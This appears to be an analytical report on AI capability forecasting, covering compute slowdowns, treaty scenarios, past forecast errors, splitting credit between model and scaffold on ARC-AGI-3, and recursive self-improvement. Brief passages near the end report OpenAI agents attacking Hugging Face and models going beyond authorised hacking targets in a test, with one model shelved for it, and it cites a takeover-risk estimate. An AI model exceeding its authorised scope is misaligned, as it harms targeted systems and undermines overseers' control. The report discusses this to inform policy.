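Policy could change a forecast like METR's by changing how long the 50% horizon takes to double. Suppose the horizon is 16 hours. Reaching 167 hours, about a month of full-time work, would take $\log_2(167/16) \approx 3.4$ doublings. That is 13.5 months if each doubling takes four months, or about 24 if each takes seven. Counting from Mythos Preview's release in April 2026, the horizon would reach 167 hours in the late spring of 2027 or the spring of 2028.

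If a pause stopped all progress for three months and the trend then continued at its old rate, either date would come three months later. That delay is less than a third of the 10-month difference between the two trends. Real pauses in 2026 lasted weeks and stopped only part of one company's work.

A lasting cut in the growth of compute works differently because it lengthens every later doubling. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model of this effect. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by $A$, the efficiency of the algorithms. Better algorithms come from experiments, which also need compute. If compute for training and experiments grows at the same rate $g_C$, then after an adjustment period the growth rate of the horizon is

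$$g_h = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_C$$

Here $\gamma$ is the percentage rise in the horizon from 1% more training compute with the same algorithms, and $\lambda/\beta$ is the percentage improvement in algorithms from 1% more experimental compute. Compute therefore raises the horizon both directly and through the algorithms it helps to find. If these quantities stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute (for example, from quadrupling every year to doubling every year) halves the growth rate of the horizon, so the horizon takes twice as long to double.

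The researchers also tried a version in which the number of human researchers keeps growing as before. Halving compute growth then reduces horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%. The table shows how many months the horizon takes to grow from 16 to 167 hours.

| | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 13.5 | 23.7 |
| Three-month pause | 16.5 | 26.7 |
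| Compute growth halved, research staff still growing | 24.6 | 43.1 |
| Compute growth halved | 27.1 | 47.4 |

On the faster trend, halving compute growth causes a delay of 13.5 months, which is more than the difference between the two trends. This delay is longer for more distant milestones. Reaching 2,000 hours, about a year of work, takes 7 doublings. The pause still delays that milestone by three months, but halving compute growth delays it by 28 months on the faster trend and 49 on the slower one.

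Reducing the amount of compute has a different effect from slowing its growth. If compute quadruples every year and a treaty removes half of it once, developers need about six months to get back to where they were, which resembles a long pause. A treaty that held compute to a doubling every year would set developers further back the longer it lasted.

These numbers depend on several assumptions:

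- *The starting point is right.* If Mythos Preview's true horizon was 32 hours, the wait is one doubling shorter, which saves more time than the pause costs.
- *The cut takes effect at once.* In practice, developers would finish training runs they had already started, so much of the effect might come after the 13.5 months.
- *The pause is complete and nobody makes up for it afterwards.* Otherwise it would cost less than three months.
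- *Researchers' ideas can't make up for missing compute.* The model rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI researchers improve AI rapidly without more chips. If that happened, limits on compute would slow progress much less.

The evidence for the model is moderate. Whitfill and colleagues tested whether the horizon rises steadily with compute among models that share the same algorithms, using 30 data points from two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. A single slope fitted well, explaining about 91% of the variation within the groups, but the gains seemed to level off for the largest models. If they do level off, slower compute growth would cause longer delays than the table shows. The horizon's faster growth since 2024 is also a problem for the model. Unless compute growth sped up to match, something else has been raising the horizon, and the horizon depends less closely on compute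 than the model assumes.

### Forecasts that assume a treaty or slower investment

Whitfill and colleagues also applied their model to OpenAI's plans for compute spending, as reported in 2025, in which growth slows from about 2028. Under those plans, agents would reach 50% reliability on month-long tasks in 2033, compared with 2029 if compute kept growing at its old rate. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. This is an unusually clear forecast of how an economic decision could delay capability gains. The delay would come from a company being unable to keep multiplying its spending, without any government action.

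AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario centred on a treaty in which the US and Chinese governments agree to slow AI development. Superintelligence arrives in 2040, and the group says it would have come in 2030 without the governments' decisive action. The ten-year delay is part of the design, because the scenario recommends what governments should do. In Axios' *First look* (2026), Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project says the aim is to spread the development over perhaps a decade instead of a single year.

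According to Rodriguez and Cox's write-up of his 80,000 Hours Podcast interview, Kokotajlo gives this plan or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening. A ten-year delay with that probability would push the average arrival date of superintelligence back by six months to two years. It would move the median less, since at least 80% of the probability would still be on faster paths. This is one reason forecasters who take a treaty seriously can still publish early dates.

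Other policy-conditional forecasts estimate risk rather than dates. Paul Christiano, a former head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, thinks that developing AI along the fastest path would lead to a roughly 50% chance of an AI takeover. In lectures published by Christiano and Wiblin, he says the risk would remain "exceptionally high" with realistic policy responses, but he doesn't give a number, so we can't calculate how much he expects policy to reduce the risk. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked for many of its forecasts under specific scenarios of AI progress. Those forecasts help show how risk depends on the speed of progress, but not how a law would change that speed.

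Scenarios can also be useful without probabilities. *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts from Metaculus and FLI*, from a workshop by the forecasting site Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute, describes a scenario in which a treaty bans training runs above about $10^{28}$ operations. In it, only a few American companies can afford frontier models, and export controls have left China at least five years behind. Chinese models were about six months behind in 2026, so a treaty now would need China's agreement much sooner than the scenario suggests.

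### How earlier forecasts fared

Experts have repeatedly underestimated technical progress. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 80 experts and 89 superforecasters about AI and other risks. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had given this a 2.3% chance and domain experts 8.6% (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025). The institute's 2026 panel also underestimated progress on time horizons. While the survey was still open, METR published an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, close to what the median expert had expected for the end of December.

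Even researchers who were measuring a trend have underestimated it. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* concerns tasks that models must solve without writing out their reasoning. Using data up to April 2026, its researchers had estimated that time horizons on such tasks would reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September they estimated that GPT-6 Astra's was probably 15 to 40 minutes. This second estimate is rough because Astra solved nearly all their tasks, but it suggests that about three years of expected progress happened within months.

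*AI 2027* erred in the other direction. The AI Futures Project estimates that progress has been 70–90% as fast as in the scenario. At 75% of the scenario's speed, the automated coder would arrive in mid-2027, and at 60% in early 2028. The team didn't all agree on the scenario's dates. Eli Lifland, a co-author, says in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that the dates were close to Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. The team's model at the time gave December 2028 for a similar milestone, but Lifland's own median was 2030 because he had added time for unknown problems. He now thinks the later date looks more accurate.

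The scenario's clearest errors were about institutions. It predicted that by mid-2026 China would merge its AI projects and make an all-out effort to get compute, which doesn't seem to have happened. It also predicted that the leading company would be secure against criminal hackers and insiders by then. The AI Futures Project's largest quantitative error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, though the group wonders whether it chose a poor survey. The scenario was nearly right that China's best models would trail by about six months, since the group cites a measured gap of about seven.

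Forecasters have also misjudged what happens when people use AI at work. METR ran a randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks on large open-source projects they knew well. *Why Agent Hype can fall short of reality* (Becker, 2025) reports that outside experts had expected AI to cut completion times by roughly 40%. Tasks actually took 19% longer with AI allowed, and the programmers still believed afterwards that it had made them faster. The tools dated from early 2025 and the programmers were unusually expert, so the result is weak evidence about current agents. The recordings suggest causes such as time spent explaining jobs that the programmer could have finished quickly and checking unreliable output. Neither weak benchmark scores nor regulation would explain the forecasting error.

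Forecasts also tend to move together. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines* (2026) tracks individual forecasters and found that only one moved to an earlier date during 2025, while everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved earlier. Much of the change in Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts came from one technical assumption. They had assumed that METR's time horizon doubled every 5.5 months, and the AI Futures Project reports that they cut this to 4 and 4.5 months. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and concludes that none is especially reliable.

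Forecasters have a much longer record to learn from on technology than on institutions, because new benchmark scores come out every month, while governments rarely agree on treaties. They can correct a wrong estimate of a doubling time within a year, but they have had few chances to learn how well they predict legislation.

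## Can the two factors be separated?

Researchers can separate a model's effect from its scaffold's by experiment, but the results may allow more than one way to divide the credit. On ARC-AGI-3, the model probably accounts for somewhat more than half of the rise from GPT-5.6 Sol's official score to GPT-6 Astra's best score, though the exact share depends on a score that nobody has published. No one can do the same calculation for governance, because researchers can't rerun history under different rules, and governments and companies change their rules in response to what AI can do.

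### Why shares of credit aren't unique

The claim that the factors work only in combination could be false. A better scaffold might add the same five points to every model's score, and a looser rule might increase use by the same amount whatever the model. Each improvement would then contribute a fixed amount, regardless of the order in which they arrived.

The order matters when factors multiply. Suppose a coding assistant fixes 10 bugs a week. A new model doubles that number and a new scaffold triples it, so together they raise it to 60.

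- *Model first:* 10 → 20 → 60. The model adds 10 and the scaffold 40.
- *Scaffold first:* 10 → 30 → 60. The scaffold adds 20 and the model 30.

The model gets 20% of the credit in one order and 60% in the other. If we measure the gains in logarithms, the model gets 39% either way (log 2 divided by log 6). But the shop wants to know how many more bugs it fixed, which the logarithm doesn't measure.

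Logarithms don't help when one factor can completely block the other. Suppose a new model could do 40 jobs a week that the old one couldn't, but the company's lawyers forbid its use. The company completes none of these jobs until it has both the new model and permission to use it, so whichever comes second seems to produce all 40.

The usual compromise is the *Shapley value*, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953. It averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added, so the model and the permission are each credited with 20 jobs. This is a reasonable convention for sharing credit, but the shares depend on how many factors we count. If we split "the model" into chips and algorithms, both essential, permission's share falls from a half to a third, although nothing about the company has changed.

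### Dividing the credit on ARC-AGI-3

A full comparison needs four scores, one for each of two models in each of two scaffolds. ARC Prize tested Astra in its Standard harness, which keeps only the notes the model writes, and in the Provider Adapter, which also keeps the model's private reasoning. ARC Prize's *Results*, which runs to 20 November 2026, gives only one score for Sol. We call the missing score $x$.

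| | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | $x$ |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |

The total gain is 92.1 percentage points, and the Shapley split is

$$\text{model} = \frac{(62.7 - 7.8) + (99.9 - x)}{2}, \qquad \text{scaffold} = \frac{(x - 7.8) + (99.9 - 62.7)}{2}$$

Each formula averages the gain from changing that factor first and the gain from changing it second.

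Several clues help estimate $x$. OpenAI raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% with the same kind of memory settings. A Hacker News commenter quoted OpenAI's launch page for Astra as putting Sol in the "ballpark of ~30%" with these settings. ARC Prize's testing policy describes the public games as harder than the unpublished ones, which suggests that $x$ is above 38.3%. But Sol did worse on the unpublished games in the Standard harness, which suggests that $x$ is lower than that. If the new settings raised the log-odds of Sol's score by the same amount on both sets, $x$ would be about 25%.

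The table shows the model's share of the credit for different values of $x$, with the gains measured first in percentage points and then in log-odds.

| $x$ | Basis for the value | Model's share, points | Model's share, log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.8% | The new scaffold doesn't help Sol | 80% | 66% |
| 30% | The estimate quoted on Hacker News | 68% | 57% |
| 38.3% | Sol's score on the public games | 63% | 55% |
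| 62.7% | Sol matches Astra's Standard score | 50% | 50% |
| 95.4% | Sol's score in a more elaborate scaffold | 32% | 37% |

Changing the scale changes the size of the shares but not which is larger. On any scale, the model's Shapley share minus the scaffold's equals Astra's score in the old scaffold minus Sol's score in the new one, $x$. The model therefore gets more than half if $x$ is below 62.7%. All the clues point to a lower value than that, although ARC Prize runs each evaluation only once, so every score includes some luck.

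The last row depends on a different choice of scaffold. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that Sol scored 95.35% in a scaffold called Schema. In Schema, the model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happens, and uses it to plan. If Schema is the new scaffold, and Astra would also score about 99.9% in it, the scaffold gets two-thirds of the credit. ARC Prize hasn't verified Sol's score, which comes from the public games. The researchers also reran Sol at higher effort on any game where it scored below 80 and kept the better score.

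Anyone dividing the credit therefore has to decide first which scaffolds count. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, would exclude scaffolds made for the benchmark and allow general settings that every customer can use, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. He accepts that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considers this tolerable if testers report the settings and the cost. His rule suits a contest between models, but a business that wants its work done would have no reason to exclude a specialised scaffold.

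Publishing $x$ wouldn't make the split unique. ARC Prize has published all four scores for Astra at low and maximum reasoning effort in both harnesses. Maximum effort adds 45.2 points in the Standard harness but only 0.6 in the Provider Adapter. Effort therefore accounts for 56% of the total gain if it is raised before the harness is changed, and less than 1% if it is raised afterward. The Shapley share, which averages the two orders, is 28%, and it would mislead a user of either harness about what they would gain from more effort.

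For most AI results, outsiders can't attempt even this much. *Detecting Scaling Factors Beyond the Model* proposes that developers describe each agent under four headings (identity, policy, budget and trace) so readers can see which comparisons are missing.

### Why there is no such table for governance

For governance, the four scores would have to include the same models under different rules. To measure how the US order against Claude Fable 5 affected AI development, we would need to know how 2026 would have gone without it. Italy's ChatGPT ban allowed a comparison with neighbouring countries because it affected people's use of a finished product. That method doesn't work for developing the next model, because a developer trains one model for the whole world, so no country can serve as the comparison.

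Capability also affects the rules. Many of the restrictions of 2026 came in the same months as record benchmark scores. The more plausible explanation is that capable models alarmed people, although a simple correlation would suggest that restrictions speed up progress.

An effective rule can also look useless. Suppose a regulator tightens its rules each time models become more dangerous, just enough to keep serious incidents at five a year. The records would show stricter rules and no fall in incidents, even if there would have been fifty a year without the rules. Heating controlled by a thermostat can look useless for the same reason, because it runs harder on cold days while the indoor temperature stays the same.

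A company could run a smaller experiment by letting a randomly chosen half of its teams use an agent on sensitive code while the others wait. This would measure how the company's rule affects its own work, but not how a national law affects the pace of AI.

### When agents help to build the next model

Credit is even harder to divide if today's agents help build tomorrow's models. A scaffold that made Anthropic's engineers faster in 2025 may have led to a better model in 2026. The calculation for ARC-AGI-3 would attribute that entire gain to the model.

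Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff wrote code and documents themselves until 2023, then began copying short pieces of code from chatbots. From 2025, agents wrote and edited whole files. Claude's share of the company's code rose from under 5% before the preview of Claude Code to 80%, while code output per person rose eightfold, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The amount of code exaggerates the gain in productivity, as it does for programmers elsewhere.

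Anthropic has also compared how well Claude and human researchers choose the next step in AI research. Claude models from 2025 did better than the researchers 50% of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. This measure is closer to research than a count of lines of code, but Anthropic was again testing its own product.

OpenAI's figures measure how much its staff use agents. In the first half of 2026, the share of its research compute used to run coding agents internally grew 100-fold, so it must have started at 1% or less. Willison (2026) reproduces an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on AI rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August, which would come to $150,000 over 250 working days. The steepest rise began in late July, and Willison guesses that researchers had just gained access to the model that became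 Astra. Neither figure shows how much faster the research went. Epoch AI's study of the engineers who build Codex doesn't show this either, because it doesn't compare them with engineers working without AI.

Agents did less well on a research problem where people had already made the easy improvements. In the NanoGPT speedrun, people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and 82 improvements have made training 33 times faster. METR estimates that each 1% speedup took a person about 16 hours, or $2,500 of work. It then let six AI models continue from a highly optimised version with a budget of up to $10,000, enough to pay people for roughly a 4% speedup. The Decoder reports that agents have made only small contributions so far.

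In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare such an agent to a robot that helps pick apples. If it can reach only the low branches, it clears them quickly and then has little left to do. More robots of the same height wouldn't help much, but a taller one, meaning a better model, would reach more fruit.

### Does the research loop sustain itself?

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks whether AI could keep accelerating its own progress with no growth in human researchers or compute. It finds that the strength of the loop is a product of three quantities:

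$$L = r \times e \times c$$

Here $r$ is the percentage improvement in algorithms that eventually follows from 1% more research effort, $e$ is the proportional rise in research effort from one more point on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and $c$ is the number of ECI points gained when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient. The acceleration sustains itself if $L$ is greater than 1.

The paper puts $c$ at 6.5, based on the relationship between compute and ECI scores. It sets $r$ to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both seem to have roughly tripled each year. So $e$ has to exceed 1/6.5, meaning each extra ECI point must raise research productivity by at least 15%.

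The paper's rough estimate is 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's benefit to engineers was still uncertain. Anthropic's engineers later estimated that Claude made them four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point. That makes $L$ about 0.56. A 1% improvement in algorithms would then lead to a further 0.56%, then 0.32% and so on, for a total of about 2.3%. So even a loop that can't sustain itself could more than double the effect of other improvements.

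The estimate could easily be wrong in either direction. The fourfold gain is very likely too high. A twofold gain, at the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, would reduce $L$ to 0.28. The paper also cites an estimate that algorithms improve tenfold a year. If that is right and the other numbers stay the same, $r$ rises to 2.1 and $L$ to about 1.2, enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. But OpenAI's growing use of agents suggests that research effort is also growing faster than the paper assumed, which would lower $r$. In a note from METR (2026), two of the economists call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

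Even a self-sustaining loop might improve only some abilities. AI could become very good at optimising training programs, where a computer can check the result, while a lack of data still limited its skill at work that is harder to test. The acceleration could also run out if agents improved one part of training but another remained a bottleneck.

Better agents also feed the loop by bringing in revenue and investment that pay for more compute. The paper shows how to add this effect to the calculation but doesn't estimate its strength. Governance can weaken the effect. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A shortage of compute would slow research even at a company whose agents face no restrictions.

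### When capability leads to restrictions

Greater capability also leads to restrictions, which work against the research loop. More capable agents can cause more serious incidents, and governments and companies respond with pauses, monitoring and limits on access. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 led to several of that year's pauses.

The incident influenced what OpenAI measured as well as when it trained. It led to a new test, in which OpenAI gave models a difficult or impossible hacking task to see whether they would go beyond the target they had permission to attack. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. But OpenAI designed the test itself, and it later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra partly because that model went beyond its authorised tasks.

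A model's capability can lead to restrictions even without an incident. On a test of writing attacks that exploit flaws found between June and August 2026, Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%. Because of Astra's skill at hacking, OpenAI released it with safeguards that made it refuse to write such attacks, even for people trying to protect their own systems. OpenAI planned to relax the limits for defenders within weeks.

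The timing of restrictions depends on what officials and managers expect to happen as well as on incidents. Anthropic's managers, for example, acted on their expectations when they delayed the company's next model.

Restrictions can also act directly on the research loop, as would the waiting period that Dario Amodei has proposed before a new model may help to build its successor. The effect of this rule would depend on the technology. It would slow progress only a little if agents contribute little to research, but a lot if $L$ is close to 1.

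### A version of "both matter" that predicts something

The claim that both factors matter is testable only if it names the constraint that currently limits a result and predicts that relaxing any other will do almost nothing. Otherwise, people can always blame a new scaffold's failure on a model that wasn't ready for it. This test also works whether gains are measured in percentage points or log-odds, because a gain of zero is zero in both. For example, if memory was Astra's main constraint on ARC-AGI-3, more reasoning effort shouldn't make up for lost memory. The results support this, since Astra scored far lower at maximum effort in the Standard harness than with no reasoning effort in the Provider Adapter.

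A large company could test the claim for models and rules by randomly assigning its software teams to an older or newer model, and to a strict or loose policy on what the agent may do without approval. It would then count the working features that reached customers over several months.

- If capability is the constraint, the newer model will raise output under both policies, and the looser policy will do little.
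- If the rules are the constraint, the looser policy will raise output with both models, and the newer model will do little.
- If each gates the other, neither change will do much alone, but both together will do a lot.

A fourth result, where each change adds about the same amount regardless of the other setting, would count against the combined view. The company would also have to record any harm the agents caused, because a loose policy could raise output and still be a bad idea.

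Similar tests could show what limits AI research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If they expected little from either alone but a great deal from both, that would suggest that neither can easily replace the other, and that adding AI researchers without adding compute would achieve little. Managers may guess badly, so the paper favours a randomised trial of how much extra capability raises productivity. A developer could run one by giving a new model to randomly chosen research teams a few weeks before the others. Comparing the teams' progress would help to estimate $e$, and therefore how much a legal waiting period would slow research.
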